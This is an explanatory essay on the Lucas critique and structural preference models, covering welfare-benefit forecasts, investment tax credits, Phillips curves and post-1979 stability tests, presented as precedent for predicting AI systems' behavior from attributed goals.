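# The Lucas critique and structural preference models as precedent for predicting behavior from goals

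## Two ways to predict behavior, and why new situations tell them apart

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas published an argument, now called the Lucas critique, about why forecasts fail when governments change policy. He used examples from consumer spending, investment and inflation to argue that people adjust to the rules they live under, so a statistical pattern in their behavior can break when the rules change. A model built on what people want and what limits them should predict behavior better, because a new tax or subsidy changes the limits but not what people want. Economists have tested that claim by forecasting behavior under policies that their data did not cover and comparing the forecasts with what people then did. Researchers face a similar question when they explain an AI system's behavior by a goal and want to know how the system will act in a new situation.

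One objection to predicting behavior from goals is that any behavior fits some goal. Economists and AI researchers usually write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed how to construct, for any agent, a utility function that it maximizes, by assigning 1 whenever the agent does what it would in fact do and 0 otherwise. Under such a function, even a creature that only twitches, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, maximizes its utility. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) mentions an even less informative utility function, which gives every outcome the same number and so yields no substantive predictions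 that could turn out false.

The proposed answer is to judge a goal by what it rules out in situations nobody has observed yet. A goal attribution is the claim that a system behaves as it does because it pursues a stated goal, and a goal-based prediction is based on what would serve that goal in a new situation. Shah's recipe supports no such prediction, since whoever applies it must already know what the agent will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, defend talk of goals and beliefs because it lets an observer anticipate behavior in untested settings. Animal psychologists have long used this idea in experiments. In a version described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), experimenters move the water in a maze that a rat has learned to run. They infer that the rat was after the water if it soon stops going to the old spot,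 and that it was acting from habit if it keeps going there.

### Terms

A commuter's choices can illustrate all the terms. He drives to work when it rains and cycles when it is dry. His employer has always let staff park for free, but next month it will start charging $8 a day.

A *regime* is the set of rules and incentives under which people act. Free parking is one regime and the $8 charge is another.

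A *reduced-form model* is a fitted relation between circumstances and behavior that doesn't explain why people behave that way. "He drives on nine rainy days out of ten" is a reduced-form model of the commuter. It may forecast very well while parking stays free, but it has no variable for the parking charge. The standard example in labor economics, which Galiani and Pantano (2021) use throughout *Structural Models*, is an equation that predicts a person's hours of work from the wage, other income and personal characteristics.

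A *structural model* derives the behavior from preferences, constraints and beliefs, each of which the modeler estimates or assumes separately. *Preferences* are what the person wants, and *preference parameters* are the numbers that describe them, such as how much our commuter would pay to arrive dry. *Constraints* are what he can do and what each option costs. He owns a car and a bicycle, and a day's fuel costs $3. *Beliefs* are what he expects, for instance that the rain will last until evening. If arriving dry is worth $15 to him, the model predicts that he will keep driving in the rain at a total cost of $11. If it is worth $9, the model predicts that he will cycle.

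Galiani and Pantano write that the usual structural model assumes the modeler has correctly identified a person's goal and the person finds the best way to pursue it. Economists have grown more doubtful of both assumptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) drops the second, comparing an agent's behavior with models of how an agent pursuing the goal would act at every level of competence.

*Invariance* is the property of a parameter that keeps its value when the regime changes. The commuter's dislike of rain is invariant if the parking charge doesn't change it, but it would not be if the charge came with a campaign that made him proud of arriving wet. The idea is older than Lucas's paper. A contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* credits it to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who wrote of the "autonomy" of a parameter that stays the same while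 other things change.

*Identification* is the question of whether the available data could in principle single out one value of a parameter. While parking is free, a record of the commuter driving in the rain shows only that arriving dry is worth more than $3 to him. Values of $9 and $15 fit that record equally well but lead to opposite forecasts for next month. Ten more years of the same record would not help distinguish between them, but a period of expensive fuel might, because driving would cost him more.

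An observer who knows a system's goal exactly may still be unable to identify its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned precisely how well each one works. Their equations give the treatments average scores of 0.4 and 0.6 on the outcome the system maximizes. The system must then treat patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues write down two models of the disease that agree on everything anyone has observed. The scores for the new patients are 0.2 and 0.8 in one model, so the system should choose the second treatment, but 0.8 and 0.4 in the other, so it should choose the first. Nobody can tell from past behavior which model the system has learned.

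*Held-out policy validation* means estimating a model without data from one regime, forecasting behavior under that regime, and comparing the forecast with what happened. A modeler would estimate the commuter's preferences using only the months of free parking, forecast how often he will drive in the first month of the charge, and then count the days his car is in the lot. The forecast needs *auxiliary inputs*, facts besides the preferences, such as the number of rainy days that month. An unusually dry month could make the forecast wrong even if the preferences were right. The test also needs a *baseline predictor*, a simpler method for comparison. If "he will drive as often as last month" predicts just as well, the result does not favor the structural model.

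Researchers typically alter a model until it fits the data they have, the economists Todd and Wolpin (2023) explain in *The Best of Both Worlds*, so a test of fit on the same data is more likely to produce a pass. Holding some data back guards against this. A randomized trial is an especially good source of held-out data because chance decides who gets the program. The two groups are therefore alike even in traits that nobody measured, and a bad forecast counts against the model. As far as Todd and Wolpin know, David Wise was the first to use a trial this way, in 1985. He estimated housing demand from families without a rent subsidy, then forecast how a subsidy would affect families who were offered one.

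Holding data back makes a model's estimates less precise, but modelers who are rewarded for fit and see all the data have a reason to adjust their assumptions after looking at the results. Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin studied this trade-off in 2016 with an imaginary policymaker who hires two modelers and rewards them for fit. In Schorfheide and Wolpin's numerical example, the policymaker did best by withholding half the sample and giving the modelers only the treated group or only the untreated one.

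### A welfare benefit, forecast before it exists

Researchers can sometimes forecast behavior under a new rule using only data from the old regime, by finding people who already face the choice that the rule will create for others. For example, a grant of 50 to a worker with 100 in unearned income puts that worker in the position of someone who already has 150. Todd and Wolpin (2006) set out this case and several kinds of wage subsidy in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, each time comparing people outside the program with one another.

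Their 2023 paper applies the method to a welfare benefit. A government plans to pay a benefit *b* to unmarried mothers who do not work outside the home. Each woman has unearned income *y* and could earn a wage *w*. Let *L* equal 1 if she stays at home and 0 if she works. Under the old rules she can consume

C = y + w(1 − L),

and once the benefit exists she can consume

C = y + w(1 − L) + bL.

Since bL is the same as b − b(1 − L), the second equation becomes

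C = (y + b) + (w − b)(1 − L).

This is the old budget with y + b in place of her income and w − b in place of her wage. She now loses the benefit if she works, so she gains less by working than she used to.

Suppose a woman has an unearned income of 100 a week, a possible wage of 300 and a benefit of 120. Her counterpart under the old rules has an unearned income of 220 and a possible wage of 180.

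| | Consumption if she works | Consumption if she stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Income 100, wage 300, no benefit | 400 | 100 |
| Income 100, wage 300, benefit of 120 | 400 | 220 |
| Income 220, wage 180, no benefit | 400 | 220 |

The last two rows are identical. If the women care only about consumption and time at home, and have the same tastes, they should make the same choice.

To turn this into a forecast, a researcher surveys women before the program starts and records their income, wage offers, number of children and whether they work. For each woman, the researcher finds others with the same number of children whose income is higher by the amount of the benefit and whose wage is lower by the same amount. The predicted change for her is the share of those women who work minus her own status (1 if she works, 0 if not). The average of these changes over the whole sample is the predicted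 effect on employment. Suppose 80 percent of the women with an income of 100 and a wage of 300 work, compared with 60 percent of those with an income of 220 and a wage of 180. The forecast is that a benefit of 120 will cut employment in the first group by 20 percentage points.

The method is attractive because the researcher needs no formula for what the women want. The researcher uses economic theory only to choose whom to compare, and the comparison itself is reduced-form. But the method depends on two conditions that can fail. First, the sample must contain the matches. A woman with a possible wage of 100 would need a match with a wage of minus 20, and there is none. Second, unmeasured tastes must be unrelated to income and wages. If women with low wages also tend to be less keen on working for other reasons, the matches will work less than the first group would, and the forecast will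 exaggerate the drop.

Some programs also put people in positions that nobody occupied before. When women choose their hours, a benefit that shrinks as earnings rise and then runs out puts a kink in their budget that women who earn only a wage don't have. Galiani and Pantano similarly argue that a researcher can use independent variation in wages to learn how wages affect hours, but may need the full structural model to predict the effects of a first-ever income tax with complicated brackets.

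For a benefit that shrinks with earnings, Todd and Wolpin accordingly write out the preferences. Their utility function is

U = C + αL + λCL,

where α is the value a woman puts on being at home and λ allows consumption to be worth more or less to her when she is there. They show that a researcher can estimate both from data gathered before the program, given some assumptions about how unmeasured tastes and wages vary and at least one variable that shifts wages without affecting preferences. With the estimates in hand, the researcher can try out any benefit level or rate of reduction.

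When λ is zero, the woman with an income of 100 and a wage of 300 works under the old rules if 400 is at least 100 + α, meaning that being at home is worth no more than 300 to her. The simple benefit lowers this limit to 180, so women with the same income and wage stop working if being at home is worth between 180 and 300 to them.

### When claiming carries a stigma

All of this assumes that the benefit matters to a woman only as money. Todd and Wolpin next suppose that claiming it also carries a stigma, which lowers her utility by φ. She can now work, stay at home and claim, or stay at home without claiming.

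With λ still at zero, a stigma of 50 makes the benefit of 120 worth only 70 to her. She then stops working if being at home is worth more than 230, not the 180 in the earlier forecast. With a stigma of 150, she would never claim the benefit, and the program would have no effect on her. The forecast from pre-program data is the same whatever the stigma, and it is right only if the stigma is zero.

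More data from before the program cannot fix this problem, because no woman in those data had a benefit to claim or refuse, so every value of φ fits them equally well. The model may describe past behavior perfectly, with all its other parameters correct, and still give a badly wrong forecast. A researcher would need outside evidence on how much women dislike claiming.

Some feelings about a program don't make the forecast wrong. In their 2006 paper, Todd and Wolpin consider a wage subsidy that makes people feel good by an amount that doesn't depend on how much they work. The feeling adds the same number to every option, so it doesn't change which one people choose, and the forecast still holds. Stigma makes the forecast wrong because it applies to only one option.

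Once the program is running, researchers can estimate the stigma from the share of eligible women who stay at home and do not claim. This requires accurate records of who is eligible, since a woman wrongly listed as eligible looks just like one who is ashamed to claim. Where stigma is likely, Todd and Wolpin recommend estimating the model on the group that was offered the benefit and forecasting the behavior of the group that was not. The estimated model can then also forecast behavior at other benefit levels, provided that the benefit level does not itself change the stigma. Holding out the treated group instead, as Todd and Wolpin did with a school subsidy in Mexico, requires assuming that taking part does not in itself make people better or worse off.

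## Lucas's 1976 argument, step by step

In the early 1970s, economists argued about national economic policy almost entirely with large statistical models. A model had separate equations for consumer spending, business investment, wages and prices, each fitted to past data. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote their common form as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) describes the economy in period t, such as its output and prices. The outside influences x(t) include government choices such as tax rates, and ε(t) is random shocks. The parameters θ are numbers economists estimate from data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend.

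To evaluate a policy, an economist estimated θ, wrote down a future path for x under that policy, and ran the equation forward with the same θ. The economist then did the same for a rival policy and compared the two simulations. Economic theory suggested which variables belonged in each equation, but θ described people's behavior rather than their goals.

Lucas argued that such simulations could give no useful information about what the policies would do. Even an economist who knew θ exactly would predict their effects wrongly, because the change in policy would change θ.

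### Why good forecasts were no defense

The models forecast well a few quarters ahead, and under the equation this was strong evidence in their favor. If θ is fixed and well estimated, only the shocks cause forecast errors. Small errors then imply small shocks, so long simulations should be reliable too.

But the forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures for 1929 to 1946 were easy to get and their extreme values should have made the estimates more precise. They refitted their equations often. When an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average recent error. Lucas credited these intercept adjustments with making the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, a major model of the time, better than those from its published equations.

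He thought the forecasters were right to do this. His point was that their success supported a different picture of the economy, one that Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed, in which the parameters drift:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t+1),

where η is a random step. Suppose that the share of extra income that households spend moves by about 0.01 each quarter, up or down. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating it will be off by about 0.01 next quarter, which hardly matters. After 25 years the typical error is 0.1, and it keeps growing without limit. The same forecaster can therefore be accurate about the next quarter and know nothing about the long run. Since a good short-term record fits both pictures, it is no evidence that the model can evaluate policies.

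Lucas considered the possibility that estimates of θ were still changing because the big models were only about ten years old and their builders had not yet found its true, stable value. But economic theory gave him a reason to expect that θ would never settle, though he wrote that he would not be sorry to be wrong.

### Why the parameters move

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had described the general danger in 1944, with the example of a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. That relation is good enough for driving, but it can fail if any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics that describe individual parts still hold when other parts change. Developing an idea from Frisch, Haavelmo called a relation more autonomous if it holds under a wider range of changes.

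Haavelmo's example from economic policy is close to Lucas's. In his model economy, prices fall if banks set interest rates high enough. Suppose that for some years the banks raise rates whenever lending exceeds savings, which is also when prices rise. Rates and prices then rise together, and an economist could fit an accurate equation linking them. Anyone who used it to plan a new interest policy would wrongly conclude that raising rates raises prices. An economist cannot see this problem from the form of the equation, and has to know something about how banks, savers and firms behave. Haavelmo called the search for autonomous relations an art.

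In *Econometric Causality*, the economist Heckman (2023) defines structural parameters as those that are invariant to a class of interventions, "not necessarily all".

Lucas argued that a change of policy would change θ. The function F is made up of people's decision rules, such as how much a household saves out of its income or how much a firm invests at a given tax rate. Each rule is best only for someone with particular expectations about future incomes, prices and taxes. Unless the future is irrelevant to the decision, the problem of finding the best rule cannot be stated without such expectations. An economist who simulates a new policy with the old θ is therefore assuming that people keep expecting the old policy while living under the new one.

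To correct the forecast, the economist needs a theory of what people will expect instead. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) had proposed that people's expectations are, on average, the predictions that the relevant economic theory would make from the same information. Muth argued that if the theory predicted much better than firms did, someone who knew it could make money by storing goods, running a firm or selling forecasts, until the advantage was gone. He did not claim that business owners solve equations, that they all agree or that they are always right. He cited survey findings that the average expectation in an industry was as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although people tended to underestimate the size of changes.

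Muth's main example was a market in which producers, such as farmers growing a crop that can't be stored, must decide how much to make before they know the price. If only the weather disturbs the harvest, and one year's weather is unrelated to the next, last year's price doesn't help predict this year's, and the farmers should expect the usual price. If the disturbances are permanent, as with new farming methods, the best forecast is a weighted average of past prices. When buyers respond to price twice as strongly as farmers do, Muth's equations give last year's price a weight of two-thirds and the price of the year before a weight of two-ninths, and the weight keeps falling by a factor of three with each earlier year. An economist who fitted the farmers' forecasting rule under one kind of disturbance would mispredict their planting under the other, even though the farmers want profit just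 as much in both.

### Consumption: a supplement that people know is permanent

Lucas began his examples with consumer spending, where he thought the theory was soundest. Milton Friedman had argued that people base their spending on their *permanent income*, the steady income that would be worth as much to them today as the uneven income they expect. In symbols,

permanent income = (1 − β)[y(t) + βE y(t+1) + β²E y(t+2) + …],

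where y is income, E marks an expectation, and β, slightly below 1, is the weight a person puts on next year relative to this year. Apart from random variation, people spend a share k of their permanent income.

Friedman supposed that people estimate their future income by averaging past incomes, with less weight on the more distant years. His justification was informal, as QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains, and in 1960 Muth worked backward to find circumstances in which this method is the best one. It is the best when income has a lasting part, which shifts by random steps, and a transitory part, which is unrelated from year to year. The best forecast for every future year is then

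(1 − λ)[y(t) + λy(t−1) + λ²y(t−2) + …].

The more of the variation in income is transitory, the closer λ is to 1 and the less a single good year counts. Putting this forecast into Friedman's formula gives an equation for spending:

c(t) = k(1 − β)y(t) + kβ(1 − λ)[y(t) + λy(t−1) + λ²y(t−2) + …] + u(t),

where u(t) is the random variation. An economist who watched such a consumer for many years would find that this equation fits well, even if he had hit on it by trial and error.

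Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. Let k be 0.9, β be 0.95 and λ be 0.6. The consumer's permanent income immediately rises by $1,000, so spending rises by $900. The standard method adds $1,000 to each year's income and leaves the equation unchanged. It treats the first payment much like a one-year windfall, and predicts the full response only after the supplement has been in the average for a long time. The predicted share of the true effect in year n is 1 − βλⁿ.

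| Year of the supplement | Predicted rise in spending | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $387 | $900 |
| 2 | $592 | $900 |
| 3 | $715 | $900 |
| 5 | $834 | $900 |
| 10 | $895 | $900 |

The error shrinks over time in this example, but Lucas used a growing supplement to show that the standard method can be wrong even in the long run. If the supplement grows by 2 percent a year and the consumer knows it, spending rises in anticipation of the larger payments. With the same values of k, β and λ, the equation's prediction settles at about 60 percent of the true effect.

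A random supplement causes a different error. If the government pays or collects unpredictable amounts that average zero, average spending does not change, but consumers who understand the policy will give less weight to any one year's income, so λ rises. The old equation therefore mispredicts how much spending fluctuates, and the error persists however long the policy lasts.

An even simpler relation, the slope of spending on current income, has the same weakness. In Friedman's model, the slope equals k times the share of income variance that comes from permanent income. If k is 0.9 and the share is one-half, an economist would find that people spend 45 cents of an extra dollar. If the government then halved the variance of transitory income, the share would rise to two-thirds and the slope to 60 cents.

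The preference parameters k and β stay the same in all these examples. The forecasts fail because the fitted equation incorporates the consumer's old method of forecasting income, which the new policy makes out of date.

### Investment: a tax credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new equipment. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such tax changes affect business investment, in work that Lucas considered the state of the art. They treated every tax change as permanent. But governments that use a credit to fight recessions want it to be temporary, because a temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest now rather than later.

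To see how much this matters, suppose that a firm buys a machine for a price of 1 and receives a credit of s(t), so that it pays 1 − s(t). Over the next year the machine brings in an after-tax return R and loses a fraction δ of its substance. What remains is worth (1 − δ)(1 − s(t+1)), because a buyer could get new equipment with next year's credit. If r is the cost of capital, firms invest up to the point where

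1 − s(t) = [R + (1 − δ)(1 − E s(t+1))] / (1 + r).

Solving for R gives the return that a machine must bring in to be worth buying:

R = r + δ − [(1 + r)s(t) − (1 − δ)E s(t+1)].

The term in square brackets is the amount by which the credit lowers the required return. As firms add machines and produce more, the price of their product falls until the return on a machine drops to the required level. Lucas assumed that the demand curve for the product is a straight line, so the extra capital is proportional to the bracketed term.

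With Lucas's values of r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, a 10 percent credit on a $100,000 machine saves the firm $10,000 today, which is worth $11,400 a year later. If the credit is permanent, the used machine will have to compete with new ones that also carry the credit. This lowers its value by $8,500, so the firm is only $2,900 better off. If the credit is about to end, the used machine keeps its full value and the firm gains $11,400.

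Firms may also wait for a credit that they expect. Lucas let q be the probability that the credit is on next year if it is off now, and p the probability that it is on next year if it is on now. In a year with the credit, the part in brackets is (1 + r)s − (1 − δ)ps. In a year without it, the part in brackets is −(1 − δ)qs, which is negative because a machine bought today will lose value if the credit returns. Switching the credit on therefore changes the part in brackets by

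s[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)].

A credit that firms never expected but now believe to be permanent has q = 0 and p = 1, which gives s(r + δ). This is the case that Hall and Jorgenson assumed. A credit that is on every other year has q = 1 and p = 0, which gives s(2 + r − δ). The ratio of the two effects is

(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ) = 1.99 / 0.29,

or about 7. For a more realistic case, Lucas took a credit that stays off for five years on average and then lasts for one, so that q = 1/5 and p = 0.

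| What firms expect | Change in the required return on a $100,000 machine | Ratio to the permanent credit |
|---|---|---|
| A surprise credit that is permanent | $2,900 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, on for one | $13,100 | 4.5 |
| On every other year | $19,900 | 6.9 |

The firms in all three rows have the same machines, customers and desire for profit, and differ only in what they expect the government to do.

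The exact ratios depend on the convenient assumption that firms reach their desired capital within one year. The ratios shrink as that period lengthens. Lucas thought a more realistic delay would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat, but the true stimulus could still be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied.

The ratios also compare years with and without the credit under a single regime, so they do not measure the effect of adopting that regime. In the five-year case, firms invest less in the years without a credit than they would if no credit had ever existed, because each machine carries an expected loss of $1,700. A government that counted only the extra investment in credit years would overstate the policy's benefit.

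### Inflation: a stable relation that offers no lasting gain

In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of unemployment and wage growth in the United Kingdom over nearly a century. Economists came to believe that governments could use such relations, called *Phillips curves*, to trade higher inflation for lower unemployment. Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that a permanent rise in inflation would not change average unemployment. Economists tested this claim by simulating the major models, and every result contradicted it. Lucas replied with a small model that used output instead of unemployment. In this model, a permanent rise in inflation has no effect on average output, but the usual tests would find one.

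Suppliers in many separate markets sell the same good. Each sees the price in his own market but not the general price level. A higher price might mean that local demand has gone up, in which case it pays to produce more. It might also mean that all prices have gone up, in which case it does not. Let P be the general price level and Pᵉ the level that people expected from past information, both in logarithms, so that differences are roughly percentages. If σ² is the variance of the general level around its expected value and τ² the variance of local differences, the supplier's best guess is that a share

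h = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any surprise in his price is local. Suppose that he raises output by g percent for each 1 percent by which he thinks his relative price has risen. Over many markets the local differences cancel out, and total output is

output = normal output + gh(P − Pᵉ).

Suppliers produce more than normal only when the general price level is higher than they expected, because they wrongly attribute part of the rise to local demand.

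Now let inflation vary unpredictably around an average of π, which everybody knows. The price surprise is then inflation minus π, so

output = normal output + gh(inflation − π).

If g = 1, h = 1/2 and inflation averages 2 percent, output in the data is above normal by half of inflation, minus 1 percentage point. This relation holds year after year, and adding past inflation to the equation doesn't improve it. An adviser might conclude that a steady inflation of 6 percent would keep output 2 percent above normal. But once people know that inflation averages 6 percent, π is 6, and output is above normal by half of inflation, minus 3 percentage points, which is zero at 6 percent inflation. The slope is unchanged, but the intercept has fallen by 2 percentage points, which cancels the gain the adviser expected.

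The slope can change too. If the new policy triples σ², the variability of the general price level, while local differences stay the same, h falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Suppliers now attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, so a surprise of a given size raises output by half as much as before.

The usual tests missed all this because of how they defined the long run. Suppose that inflation is persistent, so that a fraction ρ of this year's rate carries over to the next. People take this into account, and the equation becomes

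output = normal output + gh × inflation − ghρ × last year's inflation − ghπ,

where π is now the average of the part of inflation that does not carry over. Economists would add the two inflation coefficients and call the result, gh(1 − ρ), the long-run trade-off. With ρ = 1/2 and the earlier values it is 0.25, so they would conclude that each point of permanent inflation raises output by a quarter of a percent forever. In the model, a permanent rise that people know about still does nothing. The sum of the coefficients reflects how inflation behaved in the past, and a new inflation policy changes that behavior.

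In *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, a 2013 post on Uneasy Money, David Glasner objected to this example. He argued that because the model has only one good, the only economic disorder it allows is a mistake about the general price level. If high output in one market raised demand in others, departures from normal output might build on each other, and average output might then depend on the price level. Glasner called this a conjecture and had not worked out a model of it. His objection concerns whether inflation really has no lasting effect on output. One example cannot settle that question, but it is enough to support Lucas's narrower point that a stable fitted relation does not establish a lasting trade-off.

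### What a forecaster still needs to know

Lucas claimed little originality. He wrote that most of his essay was implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and, earlier, Frank Knight. He added that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, and pointed to Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen in particular, although he also took from Tinbergen the name "theory of economic policy" for the practice he attacked.

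Marschak's 1953 contribution concerned policies that nobody has tried. Heckman (1999) explains it in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* with the example of a new tax on a good. If the tax had existed before, an economist could look up its past effects, adjust for other changes, and ignore why people behaved as they did. For a new tax, the economist needs to know separately how buyers and sellers respond to prices. Suppose buyers want 120 − 2P units at a price of P and sellers offer 3P. Without a tax, the price is 24 and people trade 72 units. With a 50 percent tax, buyers pay 1.5 times what sellers receive. If P is now the price sellers receive, setting 120 − 2(1.5P) equal to 3P gives a price of 20 for sellers and 30 for buyers, with 60 units traded.

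This works because a buyer responds to a higher price in the same way whether a tax or a shortage caused it, so past changes in price can stand in for the missing changes in tax. Todd and Wolpin rely on the same kind of substitution when they match women by income and wage. Heckman stresses that the forecast needs this link between past data and the new policy as well as the structural parameters. If a government introduced random taxes where people had never faced such uncertainty, past data would contain nothing comparable, and even correct equations for buyers and sellers would not help. Heckman quotes Knight's 1921 remark that a problem of knowledge exists only because the future differs from the past, and can be solved only if the future is also like the past.

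What Lucas added to Marschak, in Heckman's account, was an explicit treatment of expectations. An equation that leaves out what people expect will look unstable whenever a new policy, or anything else, changes those expectations. Lucas therefore proposed that θ should depend on the government's policy rule, here called μ:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(μ), ε(t)).

A new rule changes the path of x, as in the old method, but it also changes θ. In the consumption example, a forecaster can work out the change in θ by keeping k and β fixed, calculating the best income forecasts under the new rule, and deriving a new spending equation from them.

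The calculation assumes that people and the forecaster both know the new rule, and that it is simple enough to write down. Lucas saw every reason to expect good forecasts for a tax credit that the law switches on in a stable, well-understood way. If officials make a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people will learn about the policy only gradually, and may at first notice only that the economy has become less predictable. Lucas thought that no existing or conceivable model could forecast how θ would move in that case. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

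Lucas also offered no forecast for policies that depend on deception. The economist Franklin Fisher had remarked that a government might still fool all of the people some of the time. Lucas accepted this, but replied that it was no reason to trust the old equations, which did not describe how people respond to being fooled. Even the 1962 investment tax credit, which Hall and Jorgenson had studied, was a difficult case, because the policy was new and a forecaster would have to infer what rule corporations thought the government was following.

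Lucas held that economists could not show with evidence that a wise official would do better than any fixed rule, because they can only compare one rule with another. He knew of no theoretical argument that ruled out an official doing better, and his own argument did not prove that rules produce better results than officials' judgment.

The problem affects even forecasts that look only a few quarters ahead, because an explicitly temporary income tax changes behavior at once. Some advisers had hoped such forecasts would avoid it, on the assumption that θ changes slowly. Suppose a household with $1,000 a week after tax spends $900, and a one-year tax then takes $50 a week. Knowing that the tax will end, the household might cut its spending only to $895. The share of after-tax income it spends would rise from 90 to 94 percent, while a model that kept the old share would predict spending of $855.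 The transition between regimes is also harder to forecast than the end point. Heckman notes that Lucas compared economies that had settled down before and after a change, and did not analyze the transition.

A forecaster who knew exactly what consumers and firms want could thus still get each of Lucas's examples wrong by misjudging what they expect the government to do. In a 1981 passage, quoted by a reader under Uneasy Money's post, Lucas limited the theory of rational expectations further. He wrote that it is most likely to be useful for well-defined, recurring events, where people can learn the odds, and that where they cannot, "economic reasoning will be of no value".

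Lucas made only a modest case that preferences themselves are stable. The same reader quotes him as writing that it "seems reasonable to hope" that tastes and technology do not vary systematically when policy changes. Heckman called the evidence that expectations caused the old models' instability mixed at best, and economists later tested whether parameters had shifted with policy. Haavelmo had raised a doubt about tastes in 1944. A person may know how he would respond to a price change today, but once he has responded, he is in a new position and may "see things differently." No single demand curve would then pass through all his past choices, and a curve fitted to them would fail to predict his response to the next price change.

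## Did the parameters hold still when monetary policy changed?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began fighting inflation much harder in October 1979, under its new chairman Paul Volcker. Economists describe such a change with a *policy rule*, an equation for how the bank sets its interest rate in response to inflation and the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, cites John Taylor's estimates that the bank raised its rate by 0.81 percentage points for each extra point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997.

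The difference matters because borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. If inflation rises by 2 percentage points, the old rule raises the interest rate by about 1.6 points, so borrowing gets cheaper in real terms. The new rule raises it by about 3.1 points, so borrowing gets more expensive.

If Lucas was right, reduced-form equations for inflation and output should have shifted once people expected the new monetary policy rule, while preference parameters should have stayed the same. Economists have tested both predictions by checking whether the same parameter values fit the data before and after the change. This is a weaker test than predicting behavior under a held-out policy, because the modelers had already seen what happened.

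### The reduced-form equations looked stable

*Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tested both kinds of model on quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997. In the reduced-form model, inflation depends on its own past values and last quarter's output gap, and the gap depends on its own past values and the real interest rate. In the structural model, which other economists had derived from the choices of households and firms, inflation and output depend on what people expect them to be next quarter. Estrella and Fuhrer let the policy rule change in 1979 and checked whether the other parameters changed too.

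The table gives their p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the parameters had not changed, so a small p-value is evidence that they did. The last column is for a version of the structural model in which shocks to inflation and output fade gradually.

| Periods compared | Reduced-form model | Structural model | Structural model, lasting shocks |
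|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–79 and 1979–82 | 0.66 | below 0.0000001 | 0.049 |
| 1966–79 and 1979–87 | 0.46 | below 0.0000001 | 0.044 |
| 1966–79 and 1979–97 | 0.35 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0015 |

This is the opposite of what Lucas's argument predicts. But the simple structural model predicted inflation poorly even before 1979. Its predictions had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation in that period, compared with 0.80 for the reduced-form model. The structural model's failure came entirely from the intercepts, which set the average levels of inflation and the output gap. The parameters of a bad model of preferences can shift when policy changes even if people's preferences stay the same, so the result counts against this model more than against the idea of stable preferences.

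The reduced-form model also failed a stability test. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data instead of fixing it at 1979, they found a shift in 1983 (p = 0.019). The evidence against the structural models was still far stronger.

Other studies had found little sign of the instability Lucas predicted. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, concluded that support for the critique vanishes once one discounts models of questionable design. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), traces the doubts of those who built the large models Lucas attacked. Lawrence Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein questioned whether changes in policy regime could explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Some institutions never gave up the older kind of model.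 The French Treasury, according to Goutsmedt and colleagues, used one model without explicit household and firm decisions alongside one that had them.

### Why a real shift can go undetected

An equation may look stable because it did not shift, because it shifted too little to matter, or because there are too few data to reveal a shift. To tell these apart, Rudebusch built artificial economies in which Lucas's argument is true by construction. People in them look ahead, know the central bank's rule and change their behavior when the rule changes.

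In one simple version of the model, people give moderate weight to the future. If the central bank raises its rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation, an extra point of inflation raises output in the next period by about 0.05 percent, holding past output and the past interest rate fixed. If the bank raises its rate by 2.5 points instead, the same extra point lowers output by about 0.03 percent, because people expect borrowing to become more expensive. An economist who kept using the old equation would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. But both effects are tiny compared with a typical random shock, which moves output by about 0.8 percent in a single quarter in the estimates that Rudebusch uses for the US economy.

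Rudebusch then generated 120 quarters of data under an estimated pre-1979 rule and 120 under a later one, and repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of rules and economy. On each sample he fitted a reduced-form model and ran a *Chow test*, which checks whether separate equations for the two halves fit significantly better than a single equation. If nothing had changed, the test would indicate a shift in about 5 percent of samples. With the change of rule, it indicated a shift in 4 to 16 percent of samples, depending on the equation, the rules and how far ahead people looked.

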